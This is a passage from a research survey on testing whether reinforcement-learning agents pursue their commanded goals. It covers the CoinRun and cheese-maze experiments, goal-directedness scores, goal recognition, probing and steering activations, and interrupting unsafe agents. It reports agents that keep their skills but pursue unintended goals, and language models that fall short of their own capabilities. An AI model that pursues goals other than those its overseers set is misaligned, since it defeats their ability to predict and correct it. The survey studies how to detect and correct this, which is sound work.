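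Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks. Token-level training did not succeed within a million episodes, and neither did internal RL with the jointly trained networks or CompILE, an earlier method that also discovers skills from unlabelled recordings. A version that chose a new code at every step succeeded fairly often at the start but couldn't improve. Longer actions therefore made it easier to learn from successes as well as to explore. Nachum and colleagues had found little such learning benefit in HIRO once flat agents used multi-step rewards.

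The codes give only partial control over the robot. Inserting a "go to blue" code partway through an attempt raised the success rate for reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a colour transition missing from the recordings, a code raised success from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random sampling in other layouts, so a trained policy might find better ones.

The test environments also suit the method unusually well, because their tasks consist of a few reusable subgoals with clear boundaries, and the recordings show each subgoal many times. Pretraining worked with imperfect recordings, but the metacontroller found good codes only when trained on clean ones. The models were small, and the team didn't test internal RL on a language model. For these reasons, the team itself urges caution about internal RL's large advantage.

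### Explicit hierarchies or learned ones

JARVIS-1 and MaestroMotif separate the planner from the policies that act, whereas MPO and VETTA, both from October 2026, train one policy to write every token. The hierarchy in MPO and VETTA is in how they assign credit. Neither method sets subgoals, so any division of the task has to come from pretraining or from the task's reward. "Long-horizon" is a relative term. The search attempts that Ren and colleagues analysed averaged eight turns, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

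The grid and robot experiments show that a model can learn subgoals without a designer building them in. But the same model failed at new combinations when training varied only its individual actions. For language models, Kobayashi and colleagues cite evidence that models plan when writing rhyming poems, and an older finding that internal activations contain some information about the next four tokens. Both results involve much shorter spans than a subtask with many tool calls.

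An agent may also write a plan in its output and then follow it. The plan contains subgoals even if the system has no separate high-level policy. To test whether those subgoals guide the agent, researchers could replace the plan with a different one of similar length and difficulty and see whether the agent's actions change.

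## Checking that the agent pursues the goal it was given

An agent that succeeds on only half of its commands may be unable to reach some of the commanded goals, may ignore the goal input and behave the same way whatever the command, or may competently pursue a different goal. More practice on the same tasks may help an agent that can't reach the commanded goals, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

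### One starting state, several commands

A simple test holds the starting state fixed, varies the commanded goal, and records which goal the agent achieves. Suppose the corridor agent can also stop, which ends the attempt, and that every command in training was for cell 0 or cell 8. The table shows where four different agents stop after starting in cell 4:

| Commanded goal | Sound agent | Cannot go far | Ignores the command | Runs to the wall |
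|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Cell 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Cell 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Successes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The second agent gets lost after two moves. The last agent has learned to run to the wall on the same side as the commanded cell, which was correct for every command in training. Both agents have the same success rate, but the second fails on distant goals and the last fails on nearby ones. Changing the starting cell confirms the difference. The second agent can reach cell 8 when it starts from cell 6, while the last agent still runs past cell 2 when it starts from cell 3 and is commanded to stop at cell 2.

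The third agent always stops in cell 8, so it may be trying to reach cell 8 or just repeating "four moves right" without any goal. Starting it in cell 2 shows which, because an agent trying to reach cell 8 will make six moves, while one repeating the sequence will stop in cell 6.

The scoring rule matters too. If an attempt counts as a success whenever the agent passes through the commanded cell, the wall-running agent gets a perfect score.

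Overlapping goals, like those in Craftax, make the table harder to interpret. Matthews and colleagues report success separately for each goal, but an agent may achieve one goal while pursuing another, so a high success rate doesn't prove that it followed the command. The tester should also measure how often the agent achieves each goal when commanded to do something else.

In a hierarchical agent, the low-level policy may reach every subgoal while the high-level policy chooses subgoals that lead to the wrong place. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to reach a target from the validity of the target, for agents that propose their own targets. It argues that better estimates of which targets are feasible help with both, since the agent can then reject bad proposals.

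### The coin and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate the third failure in deep reinforcement learning agents. They call it goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their agents had no goal input, and each learned from a single reward. The researchers then changed the environment to find out what each agent had learned to pursue.

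In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was later placed at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Even the original agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

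A second experiment used mazes in which a mouse had to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear in training. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

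Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, following the colour instead of the shape. In a fourth environment, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

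The CoinRun agent's policy and its value-estimating critic had learned different things. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest just before the end wall. When the researchers made this wall passable, the policy took the agent through it all 114 times it got there. Inferring an agent's goal from its value estimates could therefore give the wrong answer.

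To separate wrong goals from lost skills, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the other that it follows a fixed rule d with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) p(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) p(d)

If an agent earns little reward but its behaviour is more likely to be goal-directed than not, it has probably learned the wrong goal. In a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting cell changed. In bigger environments, the sums needed to calculate these probabilities quickly become too large to compute. It is also hard to decide in advance how likely each goal is.

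### Later evidence

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may learn to go to the corner of a maze even though going to the cheese would earn more. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always goes to the corner earns at most α less on average than the best policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, for example, the difference is at most 0.01. Ordinary training may stop at any policy within some margin ε of the best, so it can settle on the corner when α ≤ ε.

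This result shows only that the wrong goal is possible. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to make a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese is then given more and more mazes where ignoring it lowers its reward. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization if the training comes close enough to its optimum. In their experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The designer must also be able to generate levels that expose the wrong goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

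Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' preferences among many more candidate goals than the 2022 experiments, which compared a few at a time. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them further with another object. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects each, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

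For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out when fitting them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations for which no one had trained them.

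The preferences also depended on the order of training. After the second stage, agents often still preferred features of the first goal object, even if the second object didn't share them. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the yellow-gem maze had followed colour. A tester therefore can't assume which feature an agent has learned to pursue.

None of these agents received an explicit command. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), who tries to favour the intended goal by describing the task to the agent in words. But a goal input doesn't remove the ambiguity, as the wall-running agent in the corridor shows.

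### Commands that training left out

The test should therefore include commands for which the agent's likely goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a red cube and a blue ball. The tester can put both on a table with a red ball and command the agent to fetch a red ball. The object it fetches shows whether it uses the colour, the shape or both.

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) tests navigation agents in three settings. The first reuses start-goal pairs from training, which measures memory. The second uses new pairs in familiar scenes, so the agent has to infer a route. The third uses unfamiliar scenes, where the agent also has to recognise features such as hallways and walls that look different from those in training.

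Another approach is to leave a whole region of goals out of training. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on goals in one quarter of its workspace, then tested it on pushing and lifting objects to goals throughout the workspace. A network with rotational symmetry built in did better than one without it. Designers can therefore sometimes supply the pattern that connects training goals with new ones.

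*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) considers agents that learn from recordings of several policies. It separates goals that one of those policies could reach alone from goals that require stitching their behaviour together. The corridor trip from cell 0 to cell 8 requires stitching when no single policy makes the whole trip. An agent that fails only at goals that require stitching probably can't join the recordings, so we needn't suppose that it has another goal.

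New combinations are also difficult for world models, which some agents use to predict the effects of actions when planning. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (2026) tests predictions for new goals that recombine familiar states and actions, and a diverse set of models struggled with them. An agent that plans with such a model could miss its goal because of a wrong prediction.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

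The table in the corridor is easy to read, but most agents don't stop in exactly one place for each command. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It takes a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and asks how much better U predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does:

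MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|))]

Here π is the agent's policy, |A| is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions. The predicting policy π_β favours actions that lead to higher utility, and β sets how strongly. Of all policies with the same average utility, π_β is the most random, so using it for prediction requires as few assumptions as possible about the agent. Choosing the best β allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

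In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best π_β also gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have the maximum MEG of 0.69. So would a mouse that always moved away from it, because MEG measures only how predictable the choices are.

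For an agent that takes commands, MacDermott and colleagues say the utility function has to include the command. Suppose an agent in cell 4 can run left to cell 0 or right to cell 8, gets each command half the time, and always obeys. A utility function that depends only on the final cell can't predict which way the agent will run, so the MEG is 0. The MEG is 0.69 if the utility function depends on whether the final cell matches the command.

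The score has several limits:

- It depends on which outcomes the tester measures. If the agent pursues something else, the score may be misleadingly low.
- It is lower for easy goals. In a small grid with a cliff, enlarging the target region reduced the score of an optimal agent, because more policies would have reached the target anyway.
- It applies only to the situations tested. On commands for cells 0 and 8, both "reach the commanded cell" and "reach the wall on that side" predict the wall-running agent perfectly.
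- Computing it requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical in large ones.

### Allowing for what the agent can do

A weak agent that does its best may also get a low MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

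R is the agent's return, R_random is the return from random choices, and R_full is the estimated return if the agent fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, though it may still fail the task.

Their tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate R_full, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm, then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

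Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

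The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below its estimated potential. These models are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the scores.

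A low GD doesn't show what caused it. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that skips measurements could be pursuing one of those goals. The estimate of R_full also assumes that the model tries harder on the short subtasks than on the full task. If it holds back on both, its GD will be too high.

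### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can check whether an agent pursues the goal it was given. Their main objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Every description can be refined further, and the same behaviour fits many descriptions.

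They also argue that the formal models fail when agents influence one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't settle the matter either, because different internal states can produce the same behaviour. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its weights and did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs. They fine-tuned a language model with a training signal either on every token or on only a few, as a stand-in for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart, even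 on a second set of maths problems. But the classifier detected how the models were trained, which doesn't show that it could detect a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead.

One reply, which they largely accept, is that the measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. This is enough for many practical purposes. If the difference between "wants cheese" and "wants food" matters, a tester can offer the mouse bread and see which description predicts its choice. The tester doesn't need to separate descriptions that make the same predictions in every situation of interest. MacDermott and colleagues already treat their score as evidence relative to the chosen variables.

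The objection still limits what we can conclude from these scores. An agent that scores high for one goal may be pursuing a more specific goal that nobody tested, and a low score doesn't prove that the agent has no goal.

### Combining behaviour with internal representations

An agent may also choose a wrong move because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a text map of a grid, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and had to move to a marked goal cell one step at a time.

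The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The swap is a version of the test that compares the commanded goal with the one reached, and its result suggests that the model wasn't simply favouring one part of the map.

When a key was added to the map, the model sometimes picked it up even when it was useless. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour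 of the goal in the prompt. The success rate alone would not have revealed this bias, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts with a useless key and no door.

The team then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions.

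The researchers compared each move with the best moves on the true map and on the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed map. This is evidence that many errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a different goal. The share ranged from 88% in grids with few walls to 37% in the most maze-like ones, so many errors remain unexplained. Some matches may also be accidental, since there are only four possible moves and a blurred map can make a wrong move look right.

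After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map reconstructed from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe for the next move improved from 42% to 66%. A tester who reads the activations at only one moment could therefore miss the goal's location or the plan.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a map where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the team had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced activations in all layers, either at the map's tokens or just before the answer. The study shows that the model's activations contain a rough map that fits much of its behaviour, but not that this map guides the model's choices.

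## Predicting and changing what the agent pursues

When an agent pursues something other than its commanded goal, an observer who can work out what it is pursuing can still predict its behavior. The simplest evidence is the actions the agent has already taken.

### Inferring a goal from a few moves

Suppose the corridor agent moves towards its goal 90% of the time. It starts in cell 4, and an observer thinks goals 0 and 8 are equally likely. The agent then takes two steps right. An agent with goal 8 would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an agent with goal 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The observer's probability for goal 8 rises from 0.5 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988.

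This is Bayes' rule, with a goal-conditioned policy π supplying the probability of each move:

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

P(g) is the observer's belief before seeing any moves, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Goals 7 and 8 both give the two steps a probability of 0.81, so the observer cannot tell them apart until the agent reaches cell 7 and either stops or goes on. The observer doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next move, because both goals make another step right 90% likely.

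Researchers call this problem goal recognition. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes a common version that adds up the probabilities of all the plans that could have produced the observed moves, giving more efficient plans higher probability. That assumption can mislead an observer. Suppose our agent steps left first, out of habit, on 80% of its trips to cell 8. After seeing one step left, an observer who expects efficient behaviour gives goal 0 a probability of 0.9, compared with goal 8. An observer who knows about the habit compares the 0.9 chance of a left step under goal 0 with the 0.8 chance under goal 8, and gives goal 0 a probability of only 0.53.

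*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be inefficient or biased, and scores the observed moves under each policy. An earlier system, *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025), also learns its policies from data. Nageris et al. report that it outperformed methods based on hand-built descriptions in continuous environments and needed much less computing and memory.

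What the observer can infer also depends on which policies it uses in Bayes' rule. The agent that runs to the wall on the same side as its commanded cell has the same policy for commands 6 and 8, so using that policy reveals only that the command was somewhere to the right. To infer the pursued goal, the observer needs policies that reliably reach each cell. A competent agent with goal 6 would stop there nine times in ten, so when the wall-running agent steps from cell 6 to cell 7, the odds of goal 8 against goal 6 rise at least ninefold.

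*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) studied how people infer goals in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. People gave the most weight to the player's actions, but they also considered timing and whether a goal was achievable, especially when the actions revealed little. Neither people nor programs can infer a goal that isn't among their candidates, and Bayesian inference will always give some candidate a high probability if the others fit worse.

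### Subgoals as forecasts

It seems easier to predict and change what a hierarchical agent pursues, because its high-level policy outputs a subgoal before the low-level policy acts. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow a robot's decisions as steps such as "reach the stairs" and correct the robot at that level, though they add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists hierarchical policies among those people can understand from their form alone. Of the 20 works in that group, 12 focus on interpretability.

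A subgoal is a good forecast of what an agent will do if people can read it and the low-level policy reliably reaches it. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022), each subgoal is an explicit description of states. If the corridor agent's subgoal is cell 4 and its low-level policy reaches its subgoals 95% of the time, an observer who predicts that the agent will reach cell 4 will be right 95% of the time. But the forecast covers only the next few moves. Cell 4 is a sensible subgoal on the way to any cell from 5 to 8, so an observer can infer little about the final goal from it.

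The forecast fails if the subgoal is a vector with no obvious meaning, as in the versions of HIQL that learn their own representation. An observer can label each vector by recording what the agent does next, but these labels may predict its behavior poorly. Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest this, because their codes only partly controlled the robot.

A subgoal can be readable and still mislead people about where the agent will go. Suppose the low-level policy always stops two cells short. A high-level policy trained on the task's reward will learn to command cell 6 when the agent should end up in cell 4. The agent performs well, but anyone who takes its subgoals as its destinations will be wrong every time. The task's reward doesn't prevent this, because it depends on where the agent ends up and not on which subgoal took it there. Rewarding the low-level policy for reaching its subgoals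 helps, because the high-level policy has less to compensate for as the low-level policy becomes more accurate.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban, then trained a separate network for each agent to predict its next five moves. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by simulating moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model, but its network runs several rounds of computation before each move, and it behaves as if it plans. IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

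The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the current state and move, and 87% of the time when also given the plan MuZero had examined most. If errors were independent across moves, accuracy per move would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward, so representing it would not have helped the agents earn more. This matters for safety because people may care about events that do not affect the reward.

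For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran a copy of the agent in a learned model of the game to see what it did. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. They then made the models worse, for example by shrinking them or by cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random. This generally harmed move predictions based on plans less than those based on simulation, but the results for the blue square were mixed.

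None of these agents sets subgoals for a low-level policy, so the results are only indirect evidence for reading subgoals to predict behavior. The same comparison would work for a hierarchical agent. A tester could predict where the agent will be ten steps later, first from the state and commanded goal alone and then with the subgoal added, and measure how much accuracy improves.

### A cheese-seeking network

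Agents without readable plans may still represent their goals internally. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the mouse-and-cheese networks from the work on goal misgeneralization. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

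The researchers first tried to predict from the maze layout whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for path length, so the agent seems drawn to cheese that is visually close. The goal it pursues therefore depends on the situation, and a single label such as "corner-seeking" would often give the wrong prediction.

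About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

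Next, they set a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path. In 13 × 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every correct step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step path directly in less than 3% of attempts, although it could still arrive after detours. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

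Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Edits also didn't work equally well in both directions. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner could attract the agent when added but didn't repel it when subtracted.

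### Planned moves in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square of the board, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its square, yet it did far better than one trained on the board itself. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as they should if the network was refining a plan.

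To find out whether the agent uses this information, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. At each square x, they changed the activations by adding the probe's vector for a chosen answer k:

activations at x ← activations at x + w_k

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, with the range across the network's three layers:

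| Route changed | Probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Random vectors sometimes worked, with results that varied greatly between sets, but the probe's vectors worked much more often. The interventions changed only how the agent solved the puzzle, so they are evidence of control over its plans and not over its final goals.

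Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary in a similar agent. Individual channels store planned moves, with separate channels for each direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels redirected the agent's next move in 86% of cases, compared with 83% using a probe.

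They also worked out part of how the plan forms. The network's weights extend a path square by square, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The team found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

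These networks are convenient to study because their channels are laid out like the board, so a researcher can see which activation belongs to which square. A goal such as "put the cube away" has no position in a grid, so its representation would be harder to find.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Predicting an agent's behavior in a new situation also requires a model of its actions' effects. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can extract such a model from a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent by giving it commands and watching its choices, without access to its network.

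Their theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Finally, the agent must satisfy a regret bound for every goal g of this kind:

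P(agent achieves g) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves g)

For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The extraction uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the floor in cell 3 is slippery, so that a step right reaches cell 4 with an unknown probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. One trial consists of going to cell 3 and stepping right. The observer starts the agent in cell 6 and gives it a choice of two goals:

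- First move left. Then at most r of the next ten trials must succeed.
- First move right. Then more than r of the next ten trials must succeed.

The agent can't influence the trials, so it can only pick the more likely outcome, and its first move shows which one it picked. If p is 0.7, the probabilities are:

| r | At most r succeed | More than r succeed | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Right |
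| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Left |

The observer repeats the question with different values of r and sees the optimal agent switch actions between r = 6 and r = 7. Only values of p between about 0.65 and 0.74 would cause a switch there. More trials narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, it could still move right at r = 7, because the 0.383 chance of success from moving right is more than 60% of the optimal 0.617.

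Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.22 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. Even with δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.065 if the agent can handle goals with 1,001 subgoals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. With p = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is nearly five times p itself. The researchers also prove that an agent that optimises only the result of its next action need not encode any of these probabilities.

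In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. For random choices, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate in these bets without its choices giving any information about the environment.

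The theorem is little help in working out what the agent is aiming for, because the regret bound already assumes that the agent competently pursues each goal it is given. If the wall-running agent ignored the bet and moved right every time, an observer would learn nothing about the floor. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment. Their method infers the model from the policy and the goal, so it can't settle doubts about the goal. They also point out that the proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not use one to plan. The extracted model could still help with prediction, since Chung and colleagues' simulations were most accurate with a good model of the game.

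### Four ways to change what the agent does

Once an observer expects the agent to do the wrong thing, there are several ways to intervene while leaving its training as it is:

| Method | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change the commanded goal | A policy that responds correctly to the new command | Many successful tests on familiar kinds of goals, with weaker results on unfamiliar ones |
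| Restrict the subgoals | Readable subgoals and an obedient low-level policy | Mostly arguments from design |
| Interrupt | A timely warning and a better alternative | A theorem about return, and tests of action prediction |
| Edit activations | Access to the network and a known representation | Partial control in mazes and Sokoban |

Changing the command is the easiest method to apply and to reverse. But it depends on how well the agent follows commands, so it is least reliable when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Changing the wall-running agent's command from cell 8 to cell 6, for example, has no effect. The tester should therefore try the replacement command in advance, from the kinds of states where someone might need it.

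Restricting subgoals lets a person rule out some of the high-level policy's choices. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (2020) has people choose the subgoals themselves, on the grounds that they are good at identifying the essential steps of a task. However, restricting subgoals doesn't restrict the route the agent takes to reach them. If cell 5 is dangerous, removing it from the list of subgoals won't stop the agent from walking through it on the way to cell 8. The designer also has to limit the low-level policy's moves and check that it doesn't enter forbidden states while pursuing permitted subgoals.

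Interruption has the strongest theory, but the interruption theorem guarantees a better return only by the measure on which the agent's values are already based. If a high-level policy has the wrong goal, returning control to it will produce another choice that serves that goal, so a person or a separate safety program has to supply the alternative, such as stopping or handing over the controls. Chung and colleagues suggest using predictions to interrupt an agent before it does something unsafe, and warn about false alarms. False alarms can easily outnumber genuine ones. If one move in 1,000 is unsafe, and a predictor catches 90% of unsafe moves but also flags 1% of safe ones, only about 8% of its alarms will be genuine.

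Editing activations can redirect an agent that doesn't respond to commands, or that has no goal input, like the maze network. It requires the most preparation, because someone has to find the representation in each network and test what the edit does. Its failures are also the least predictable. Mini and colleagues' agent sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese, and their vectors worked in only one direction. An edit lasts only while someone keeps applying it. For a lasting change, a designer would normally retrain the agent in situations where the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a small share of levels.
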